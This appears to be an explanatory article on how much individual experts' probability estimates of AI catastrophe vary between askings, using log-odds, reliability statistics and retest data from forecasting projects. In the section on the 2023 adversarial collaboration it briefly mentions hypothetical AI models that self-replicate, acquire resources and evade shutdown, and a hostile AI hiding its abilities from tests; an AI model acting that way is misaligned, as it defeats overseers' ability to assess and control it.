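# How stable individual experts' probability estimates of AI catastrophe are across time and mood

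## What it means for a probability estimate to be stable

Surveys and forecasting projects regularly ask AI researchers and other specialists for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. "AI catastrophe" broadly covers outcomes in which AI causes human extinction, permanent collapse or mass death, but individual studies use narrower definitions, which differ. People often quote the experts' answers as if they were fixed beliefs. An estimate is stable to the extent that the same person gives the same number when asked the same question again.

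Suppose an expert puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% in March and 20% in June. She may have learned something in between, for example that a new AI system can already do what she thought was five years away. She may have no exact number in mind and have picked each answer from a range that felt about right. A bad week in June could have made every risk look larger to her. Or the March interviewer may have asked about extinction and the June interviewer about humanity losing control of AI. If she learned something, the 20% replaces the 10%, but if the difference is random, the average of the two is a better guide to her view than either one.

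Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems that seek power over humans would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and called the figure "highly-unstable, subjective". In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. The note does not explain the change, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from evidence.

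### Credence and elicitation

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, given as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects credence with betting: someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event should be willing to pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs. Willingness to bet is an imperfect measure of credence even in ordinary cases, since a person who hates gambling may refuse a bet she thinks favourable. It cannot measure credence in human extinction at all, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

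Researchers therefore have to ask people for their credences. This procedure, called elicitation, includes the wording of the question, the form of the answer and the setting. The answer people report can differ from their credence, and they may not have a precise credence at all. If someone's betting rate on the same event varied between 10% and 20% from day to day, it would be hard to say they believed the probability was exactly 14%.

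### The log-odds scale

Percentage points are a poor unit for changes in small probabilities. A rise from 50% to 51% is trivial for most purposes, while a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% makes the event eleven times as probable. Log-odds are a better unit. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
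| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The case for the log-odds scale rests on how evidence ought to change a credence. Under the rule Bayesians call conditionalization, a person who learns something sets her credence in every possibility it excludes to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. This multiplies her odds of catastrophe by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming to how likely it is if not. On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes addition, so evidence of a given strength moves everyone the same distance, wherever they start. For example, evidence with a ratio of 2.25 raises a credence of 1% to about 2.2%, 10% to 20%, and 50% to about 69%. These changes differ widely in percentage points, but each is a move of 0.81 in log-odds.

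A difference that is larger in percentage points can be smaller in log-odds, as recent expert forecasts show. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts on whether AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. For the period to 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For the period to 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. In percentage points, the speed of progress seems to matter far more over the longer period, with a gap of 8 points against less than 1. In log-odds, the gap is larger for 2030, at about 2.5, than for 2100, at about 1.7.

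People perceive numbers in a similar way. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reviews findings that the step from 0.99 to 1 feels larger than the step from 0.50 to 0.51, and that people are often better at telling probabilities apart near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Psychologists also use log-odds to model such distortions. *Dissecting Bayes*, for example, describes a model in which the log-odds of a person's estimate are a linear function of the log-odds of the true probability.

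The log-odds scale has two drawbacks. Answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, and some experts do answer 0%. An analyst who replaces a zero with 0.1% records −6.91, while one who replaces it with 0.01% records −9.21. This arbitrary choice can be larger than any real change in the data. Log-odds are also the wrong unit for expected harm. Going from 10% to 20% adds a hundred times as many expected deaths as going from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the two changes are similar in size on the log-odds scale.

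### A model of one reported number

With log-odds as the unit, a simple sum can represent any answer an expert gives:

**reported log-odds = group average + lasting personal difference + learning + effects of mood and wording + occasion noise**

The group average is the typical estimate among experts of this kind. The lasting personal difference is how far an individual expert stays above or below that average from month to month. This difference need not be an error. Bayesians disagree about how far rationality fixes a person's starting credences, and on the permissive view two people can reason faultlessly from the same evidence and reach very different estimates. Learning is the change in an estimate caused by new information. Mood and wording push the answer in a particular direction without giving any information about AI. Occasion noise, a term from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and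 Cass Sunstein's work on judgment, is the variation that remains when the same person answers the same question again and nothing she has learned explains the difference.

Two estimates are not enough to show how much of an expert's change came from learning, mood or noise. The expert who moved from 10% in March to 20% in June rose by 0.81 in log-odds. Learning might account for 0.50 of that, a gloomier mood for 0.10 and noise for the other 0.21. It is equally possible that she learned nothing. Her settled view might have been about 14% (odds of 1 to 6) in both months, with noise of −0.41 in March and +0.41 in June.

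Comparisons between different surveys are even harder to interpret, because several things change at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, where the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a nearly identical question in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the organisers had added a parenthesis to the question, respondents ticked ranges whereas the researchers had typed numbers, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. We can't tell from the two medians how much any one of these differences mattered.

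### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

Psychological testing has standard tools for separating what lasts from what does not. Harvill (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Standard Error of Measurement*, sets them out for exam scores, and they carry over to credences with some care. Each observed score is a true score plus a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the variance of the observed scores is the sum of the two variances. Test-retest reliability, the correlation across people between answers on two occasions, then has a simple meaning. Only the lasting part is common to both occasions, so

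**reliability = lasting variance / total variance**

A value of 1 means that all the variation in the answers comes from lasting differences, and a value of 0 means that it is all error. "True" is a technical term here, and the true score includes any systematic bias. This is why Harvill quotes the psychologist Julian Stanley's warning that it is not "the ultimate fact in the book of the recording angel".

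Reliability describes a group. For the likely error in one person's answer there is the standard error of measurement:

**standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)**

where SD is the standard deviation of the observed answers. Take invented figures: a group of experts whose log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a reliability of 0.75. The standard error is 1.5 × √0.25 = 0.75. If the errors follow a bell curve, an expert whose lasting view is 10% will give an answer between about 5% and 19% on two occasions out of three. A reliability of 0.75 sounds respectable, and yet a jump to 20% from such a person would be only slightly unusual.

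The same people can look reliable or unreliable depending on the group they are compared with. If the standard error stays at 0.75 but the expert is in a more like-minded group, with a standard deviation of 1.06, reliability drops to 0.50, even though nobody's estimates have become less steady. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question about AI risk, running each model five times at each reasoning setting it offered. The models received no new information between runs, so the variation within a model is close to pure noise. The reliability of a single run was 0.54, partly because the models hardly differed from one another. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, against 23.0 for human AI researchers. This result is not evidence about how steady people are, but it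 shows why a reliability figure should be reported with the spread of the group.

A reliability figure also needs the length of the interval between the two occasions. Harvill notes that a retest after six months usually gives a lower reliability than one after two weeks. Six months is long enough for an expert to learn something new about AI, and unless the analyst separates out the effect of learning, the reliability formula counts a well-founded change of mind as error. The correlation also does not detect a shift that everyone shares. If every expert's log-odds rose by 0.81, the correlation between their log-odds on the two occasions would still be 1. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* (1993), an experiment designed to distinguish systematic from random change, found a small shift of this kind. Participants judged probabilities reliably,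 but their estimates drifted slightly downwards as they became less overconfident.

A single standard error may not be accurate for every expert in the group. On the exams Harvill discusses, the largest standard error along the score scale was often more than twice the smallest. Estimates from an expert near 0.1% could likewise vary much more, or much less, than those from an expert near 50%.

### Stability, accuracy and agreement

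Reliability measures how consistent an expert's answers are. Answers that vary at random from day to day cannot track the truth closely, but an expert can also give the same wrong answer every time. More stability is not always better, because an expert who has kept the same figure through years of rapid AI progress may have foreseen the progress or may have stopped revising the estimate.

People can also hold stable estimates while disagreeing enormously with each other. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The gap is 5.3 in log-odds, more than six times the distance between the March and June answers. The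 two groups would still be easy to tell apart even if every participant's estimate varied as much as the imagined expert's did.

A group average can also stay the same while its members' estimates change. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% among 149 respondents in 2022 and 5% again among 1,321 in 2023, and the mean barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. These figures don't show whether individual researchers' views were steady, because they compare two samples without matching each person's earlier and later answers. If half the field had doubled its odds and the other half had halved them, the median could have come out the same. Another forecast did change between the two surveys,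 as the date by which respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

Only a study that questions the same people more than once can show whether individuals changed their estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, singles out the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel because repeatedly questioning a consistent membership makes it possible to follow individual changes of belief.

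### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Forecasters can estimate the chance of rain by counting how often it has rained under similar skies, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. There may be no precedent for mass death on the required scale from any cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* expresses doubt that anything in recorded history killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests took decades. Without a frequency to go on, experts rely on arguments and analogies, and which of them come to mind may vary from day to day.

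A rain forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Much of what psychologists know about forecasting skill comes from questions with that kind of feedback, and so does the reputation of superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in tournaments on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, analysed a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. They suggest that as the prospect of embarrassing feedback recedes, participants look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Consistent with this, strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. Under such conditions, an estimate can stay very steady simply because no feedback challenges it.

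Short-range results have not yet filled the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the year 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open, until the tournament's 2030 questions resolve, whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views on long-term risk.

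People who give a probability of AI catastrophe are often talking about different events. The usual shorthand in online debate is "P(doom)", which a commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains can mean an AI takeover, human extinction or the loss of all value in the future, each with a rather different probability. Formal studies state their definitions, but the definitions vary.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
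|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics and concerned | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
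| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |

An expert's estimate can seem to change when only the definition behind it has changed. In the tournament that Karger and colleagues analysed, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median domain expert's figures, for all causes together, as 20% for catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for extinction, a difference of 1.4 in log-odds. An expert who had extinction in mind in March and mass death in June could therefore more than double her answer without changing her credence in either.

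## What happened when people were asked about AI risk a second time

The most detailed record of individuals revising their estimates of AI risk comes from an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists each participant's first and last answer to the same question and the reasons they gave for any change. Participants in a forecasting tournament, a survey of AI researchers, a standing expert panel and a public lecture were also questioned twice. These projects provide less direct evidence because some asked about AI's arrival date or its general impact, and others published only group results or left about an hour between the two answers.

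### Eight weeks of argument

The question was whether AI will cause extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" by 2100. Collapse meant that the human population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

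Participants gave a first answer and then spent eight weeks discussing it. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant. Together they looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would most change their minds. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

By the end, the medians had barely moved, from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Some individuals moved further. One concerned participant dropped from 60% to 30%, one sceptic rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, and another fell from 0.1% to 0.02%. Six people finished on the number they had started with, and one changed only to correct a typing error. The table shows the other fifteen, with changes in log-odds calculated from the published percentages.

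| Group | First answer | Last answer | Change in log-odds | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | −0.42 | AI could take over without causing extinction |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | −1.25 | Growing public awareness of the risk |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | −0.29 | Recent reactions more serious than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | −0.34 | Humans' effect on other human species less bleak than assumed |
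| Concerned | 21% | 18% | −0.19 | Had not allowed for regulation |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | −0.53 | None |
| Sceptic | 3% | 2% | −0.42 | Up after discussions, then down on expected stagnation in AI |
| Sceptic | 1.5% | 1% | −0.41 | Consistency with own calculations |
| Sceptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | +1.02 | Danger of the period when AI overtakes humans |
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | −0.69 | Had been "hedging up" |
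| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | +0.18 | Uncertainty about how AI will develop |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.69 | Closer reading of the question, and AI developers' own worries |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | −1.61 | None for the fall, other people's forecasts for a partial recovery |
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | +0.34 | 77 years is a long time |
| Sceptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | +4.61 | Expected to revise upwards later, then none |

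If we leave out the typing error, the other 21 people's estimates changed by a median of 0.34 in log-odds, ignoring direction. A change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by 1.4, which would move someone from 10% to about 13% or about 7%. Four of the 21 changed their estimates by more than the imagined expert who went from 10% in March to 20% in June.

The sceptics were less steady on this scale. Nine of the ten (again without the typing error) changed their number, and the median change was a factor of about 1.7 in odds. Among the concerned, six of eleven changed theirs, and the median was a factor of 1.2. The sceptics look steadier in percentage points, because none moved by more than one point, while one concerned participant moved by 30. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute went back to a few tournament forecasters in May 2023 and that they mostly did not change their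 minds. If this refers to the same project, as the date suggests, it is a fair description of the changes in percentage points. But the sceptic who went from 0.1% to 0.02% now thought the catastrophe five times less likely, which matters when weighing the cost of preventing it.

These changes can be compared with how much participants expected the cruxes to move their estimates. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic expected such a finding to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 0.25%, a move of 0.92 in log-odds. For the concerned group, the expected rise was from 22.9% to 30.5%, or 0.39. METR announced no such finding during the eight weeks, yet the median sceptic's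 answer moved up or down by 0.56 and the median concerned participant's by 0.19. So even without the finding, a person's estimate can shift in two months by about half as much as they would expect the finding to shift it.

### The reasons behind the changes

Some of the changes in estimates were responses to relevant events. GPT-4 had just become available when the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to respond to it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited that response. The one who went from 60% to 30% pointed to a shift in public consciousness, "currently culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". It is debatable whether that shift justified cutting the odds by a factor of 3.5, since the other two gave similar reasons and cut theirs by factors of 1.3 and 1.2.

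Other participants changed their numbers after rereading the question or checking their own arithmetic. One sceptic went from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations made for a different item, and another halved an estimate of 0.2% after a step-by-step calculation gave about a hundredth of the direct answer. A third started at 0.1% and raised the estimate after realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed only in the next century. This participant later lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that output below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of the population. The definition had been on the page throughout, and neither change involved any news about AI.

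Some participants changed their estimates in response to other people's opinions. The sceptic who fell from 0.1% to 0.02% had first gone even lower, without giving a reason, and then raised the estimate with the comment "Doubling forecast in light of most people being above me." Deferring to the crowd can be sensible, and participants on both sides expected to do more of it. The sceptics' most informative crux was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030. One of the concerned group's most informative cruxes was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would have halved their estimates by then. Rosenberg and colleagues think such changes would probably serve as evidence, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has presumably learned something. But if one expert changes an estimate for no good reason and others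 treat the change as evidence, they can end up revising their own estimates too.

The oddest case is a sceptic whose first estimate was 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. On a call, this participant guessed that there was about an even chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, then realised that anyone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. (A statistical test for excess movement in forecasts rests on the same principle.) The participant raised the estimate tenfold. A later note from the participant began "Sheepishly updating again" and described endless private argument over how many zeroes should follow the decimal point. The participant cut them from four to three, another tenfold increase, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

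Removing a zero made the number ten times larger, a change of 2.3 in log-odds, but *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* labels it a downward update. The same table has a similar inconsistency involving a typing error. The participant who made the error explained that the original entry was one in ten million and should have been one in a million, but the table gives the original entry as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion. Both forecasters and researchers seem to make mistakes with numbers this small. Someone who is sure only that the risk is tiny has little reason to prefer one in ten million to one in a million, yet an analyst who takes the choice at face value will record a large change of belief. The median change of 1.4 is the same whether or not the calculation includes the participant who removed the zero.

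First and last answers also understate how much people moved. The sceptic who doubled a forecast to reach 0.02% must have been at 0.01% just before, so the total movement from 0.1% was at least 3.0 in log-odds, for a net change of 1.6. The one who worried about the definition went from 0.1% to 0.3% and then down to 0.2%, a total movement of 1.5 for a net change of 0.7. More of these paths can be reconstructed from the project's published data. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* describes, the data record a participant's overall probability of AI catastrophe again beside each crux, and the same person's figure can differ between cruxes because people revised as they went along.

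### The 2022 tournament

The sceptics had answered a similar question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration picked them partly because they had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. By April 2023, two of the eleven gave starting answers of 1.5% and 3%.

At least three things could have raised their answers above the 1% cutoff. First, the 2023 question included unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so answers to it should have been somewhat higher. Second, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the crowd's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten, which is a factor of 2.8 in odds. Third, the increase could be regression to the mean. If answers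 vary from day to day, a group selected for answering below 1% will include some people whose usual answer is higher but who happened to answer low that day. Those people will tend to give higher answers the second time, even without any new events or information.

In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views. This is a group result, so it doesn't show how steady individual forecasts were. In the adversarial collaboration, the gap between the medians also changed little, from 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds, even though 15 of 21 people revised their answers, a few of them drastically.

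The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* contains the anonymised forecasts of experts and superforecasters from the tournament, with the date and tournament stage at which each was submitted. An analyst could compare each person's successive answers on extinction from AI and calculate the typical change, using a much larger sample than the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration.

An unchanged answer may not reflect a settled view. The tournament had 59 questions. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, recalls that the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to work on more. He thought persuasion was "spread too thinly". A forecaster who left an estimate at 0.4% from July to October may have reconsidered it every week and still agreed with it, or may have been busy with other questions,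 such as those about pandemics.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offers an informal retest of one person, himself. He had put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 33%, and while writing about the tournament he considered how far its much lower figures should move him. He settled on 20–25%, a drop of 0.4 to 0.7 in log-odds, and described it as the lowest he could get the "mysterious-number-generating lobe" of his brain to go. He had new evidence in the beliefs of a large group of forecasters, but he found no rule for turning it into a number and had to rely on his own sense of what felt tolerable.

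### Asking again after months or years

Two months is a short time to look for lasting change. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed AI researchers who had answered a survey in 2016. The main question both times was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which the resurveyed researchers collectively gave this a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few of them took part that the shift was not statistically significant. The combined date also doesn't show how much each researcher's own forecast changed. The 14-year shift is about as large as the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, in which the date moved earlier.

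The best evidence on individuals over a longer interval comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the first wave of surveys, in summer 2025, the institute asked members how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They answered on the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Members divided their probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. The institute repeated the question nine months later, in the eighth wave, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

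The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute reports that 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% went more than a point higher, and 11% went more than a point lower.

Three-quarters of the experts stayed within one point of their first answer on the ten-level scale, but one point is a large difference, equal to the distance from electricity to agriculture. About 70 people moved further. The panel's averages are near 8, so most members were choosing among a few levels in the upper part of the scale, and anyone already above 9 could not rise by more than a point. The share of experts who gave level 8 their highest probability grew from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of the experts must have changed which level they thought most likely.

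The 11% who lowered their estimates are harder to explain. Everyone on the panel had lived through the same nine months of AI news, and most of those who made large changes took it as a reason to expect more impact. Random variation would produce some changes in each direction, but disagreement about what the news meant could do so on its own. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, most participants would raise their estimates of catastrophe if AI models were found to be able to replicate themselves and evade shutdown, but one concerned participant would go from 60% down to 3%. That participant reasoned that developers would only dare to run such a test openly on a system that was on humanity's side, and that a hostile system able to pass would be foolish to show what it could do.

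The question is also only loosely related to catastrophe. AI could reach level 10 by ending disease or by ending humanity, so a panellist might become more confident of a huge impact while becoming less worried about it. The Forecasting Research Institute collected a more relevant baseline in the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, when it asked members to forecast mass death from AI. Asking the same members again would show how much each person's estimates of catastrophe had changed. Members answered separately for slow and for rapid AI progress. News that AI is advancing faster than expected should change their views of which scenario is true, but gives them less reason to change the probability of catastrophe in either one. Large changes in these conditional answers would therefore be harder to attribute to surprise at the pace of AI.

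### An evening at Harvard

The shortest interval between two answers was about an hour. At the Harvard event, in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then had a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes, in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and took questions from the audience. People could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* together, so Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk.

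About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Of these, 54 ticked the same range for the probability of AI catastrophe both times, 29 ticked a higher one and 6 a lower one. The more people had already heard about the subject, the less they moved:

| Prior familiarity | People | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
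| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

(The one remaining person, who had heard nothing at all about it, moved up.)

This is rare evidence on experts and newcomers under the same conditions, and it suggests that expertise makes an estimate harder to shift with a single talk. Ten experts are too few to show how much harder. Two of the ten changed their answers, so the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 56%. The respondents also described themselves as experts. The pattern may reflect habit rather than knowledge, since people who have argued about AI for years may tick the number they usually give without checking whether they still believe it.

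The answer form could hide many changes because it offered only seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". An expert whose estimate jumped from 0.1% to 4% during the talk would have ticked the same box twice, despite a change of 3.7 in log-odds. All eleven sceptics from the adversarial collaboration would have appeared perfectly stable if they had filled in this form at the beginning and end of their eight weeks. The form could also exaggerate small changes in the middle of the scale, where a move from 39% to 41% crosses a boundary. Judging by the midpoints of the ranges, the two experts who changed their answers went down by about 20 percentage points each, but their actual estimates may have moved by much more or much less.

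Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for high risk may feel pressure to report a higher figure. Their survey had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing a talk, so its results don't distinguish persuasion from ordinary variation. The six people who lowered their estimates may have found Kestin's objections convincing, or they may have been undecided between two neighbouring answer boxes both times.

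### Why none of these is a clean retest

Measuring occasion noise in experts' estimates requires asking them the same question twice without showing them their first answer. The interval must be long enough for them to forget that answer and short enough that nothing relevant happens in between. The last condition is hard to meet for questions about AI. The panel's eighth wave was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model that fell within the range that the median expert and superforecaster had forecast for the end of the year, so panellists who answered in the final days could have seen a result that was not available to earlier respondents. The ninth wave closed on 10 June, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Even if panellists had been asked again after only two weeks,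 some would have been thinking about a government intervention that had not happened when they first answered.

News and debate make estimates look less steady than they are, but letting people see their earlier answers makes them look steadier. In the adversarial collaboration, each forecast stayed on an online platform until the participant changed it. One participant wrote of "the value I've had here until now", and another of lowering a figure "from .3-->.2". Participants only had to decide whether the existing number was wrong enough to change, so they might leave it alone even on a day when they would have given a different number without seeing it. The six people recorded as unchanged include anyone who reconsidered and kept their estimate and anyone who never went back to it. At Harvard, people could remember which of seven boxes they had ticked an hour earlier, even without seeing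 their first answer. The institute's account of the expert panel does not say whether members could see their 2025 answers.

The median change of 1.4 in odds includes real learning about regulation and GPT-4, which is not noise, and leaves out any variation that the standing forecasts suppressed. The relative sizes of these two distortions are unknown, so the true occasion noise of these 21 people might be smaller than 1.4 or considerably larger.

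Choosing people from two extremes also inflates the correlation between first and last answers, although it doesn't affect the individual changes. The correlation in log-odds is 0.98 among 20 participants, excluding the one who gave the zeroes, whose extreme answers would dominate the calculation. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the two groups, since a concerned participant who halves an estimate of 60% is still far above every sceptic. The correlation is 0.94 within the concerned group and 0.86 within the sceptics.

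The standard error of measurement from the previous section can correct for this. The 20 changes have a standard deviation of 0.59. If each of the two answers contributes equally to it, the error in a single answer is 0.59/√2, or about 0.42. These 20 people's first answers have a standard deviation of 2.7, so an error of 0.42 is small by comparison. In the more like-minded group imagined earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.06, the same error would give a reliability of 1 − (0.42/1.06)², or about 0.85. Most surveys of AI researchers do not recruit from two opposing camps, so 0.85 is the better guide to how reliable their answers would be if they moved by the same amount.

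## Telling learning from noise

The standard error of 0.42 calculated from the adversarial collaboration includes both learning and noise. A rational person's estimate changes whenever she gets relevant evidence, but there are limits on how it can change. Researchers can use these limits to look for noise without knowing the right answer or what the person has read.

### Today's estimate and next month's

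Suppose an expert puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, and a laboratory will publish the result of a safety test next month. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a bad result, which would raise her estimate to 25%, and a 75% chance of a good one, which would lower it to 5%. Her expected estimate next month is

**0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%**

which is the same as today's. It has to be, because her estimate today already covers both possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she realised that a bad result would really take her to 45%, the sum would come to 15%. She should then raise her estimate to 15% now, before the laboratory has published anything.

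The rule only requires that an expert's possible revisions, weighted by their probability, average out to zero. She can still predict that her estimate will probably fall, as long as a small chance of a large rise balances the likely small fall. For example, a person who fears a cyberattack before the end of the year should lower her estimate slightly after every quiet week, and she can predict those reductions. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore doesn't prove that someone is irrational.

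The rule applies to probabilities, not log-odds, so any test based on it has to use probabilities. In the example, the expert's log-odds are −2.20 today, but her expected log-odds next month are −2.48.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive such a test. They measure how much a person's estimate moves by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, the two are linked:

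**expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)**

The proof takes one line of algebra. When an estimate goes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The person already knows p, and on average q equals p, so on average the product is zero. The safety test shows how this works out:

| Result | Chance | New estimate | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty |
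|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 25% | 25% | 0.0225 | −0.0975 |
| Good | 75% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |

A bad result would raise the expert's estimate from 10% to 25%, leaving her less certain because 25% is closer to 50%. Averaged over both results, though, her estimate moves exactly as much as her uncertainty falls. So people should change their minds a lot only if they are also, on the whole, learning.

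An expert who answers the same question every month might alternate between 10% and 20%. Each change adds 0.1², or 0.01, to her movement, while her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.16 and then returns to 0.09. Someone who starts at 10% and eventually learns the truth should expect a total movement of 0.09, because her uncertainty falls from 0.09 to zero. The alternating expert reaches that total after nine changes but is no closer to knowing the truth.

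Random variation can easily produce a pattern like this. Suppose her settled view is 15%, and each month she answers 10% or 20% as if by tossing a coin. Her answers have a standard deviation, s, of 5 percentage points, so their variance, s², is 0.0025. She repeats last month's answer half the time and moves by 10 points otherwise, so her average squared change is 0.005, which is 2s².

The same formula holds for any independent noise with mean zero and constant variance s². Each reported change includes the noise in the new answer minus the noise in the old one, and their variances add. The noise also slightly lowers measured uncertainty, but by the same amount each time, so it does not affect the fall in uncertainty. Each re-elicitation therefore adds about 2s² of excess movement, meaning movement beyond the fall in uncertainty. For the expert who tosses a coin, the noise in 26 re-elicitations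 would produce more movement than she should expect from everything she will ever learn.

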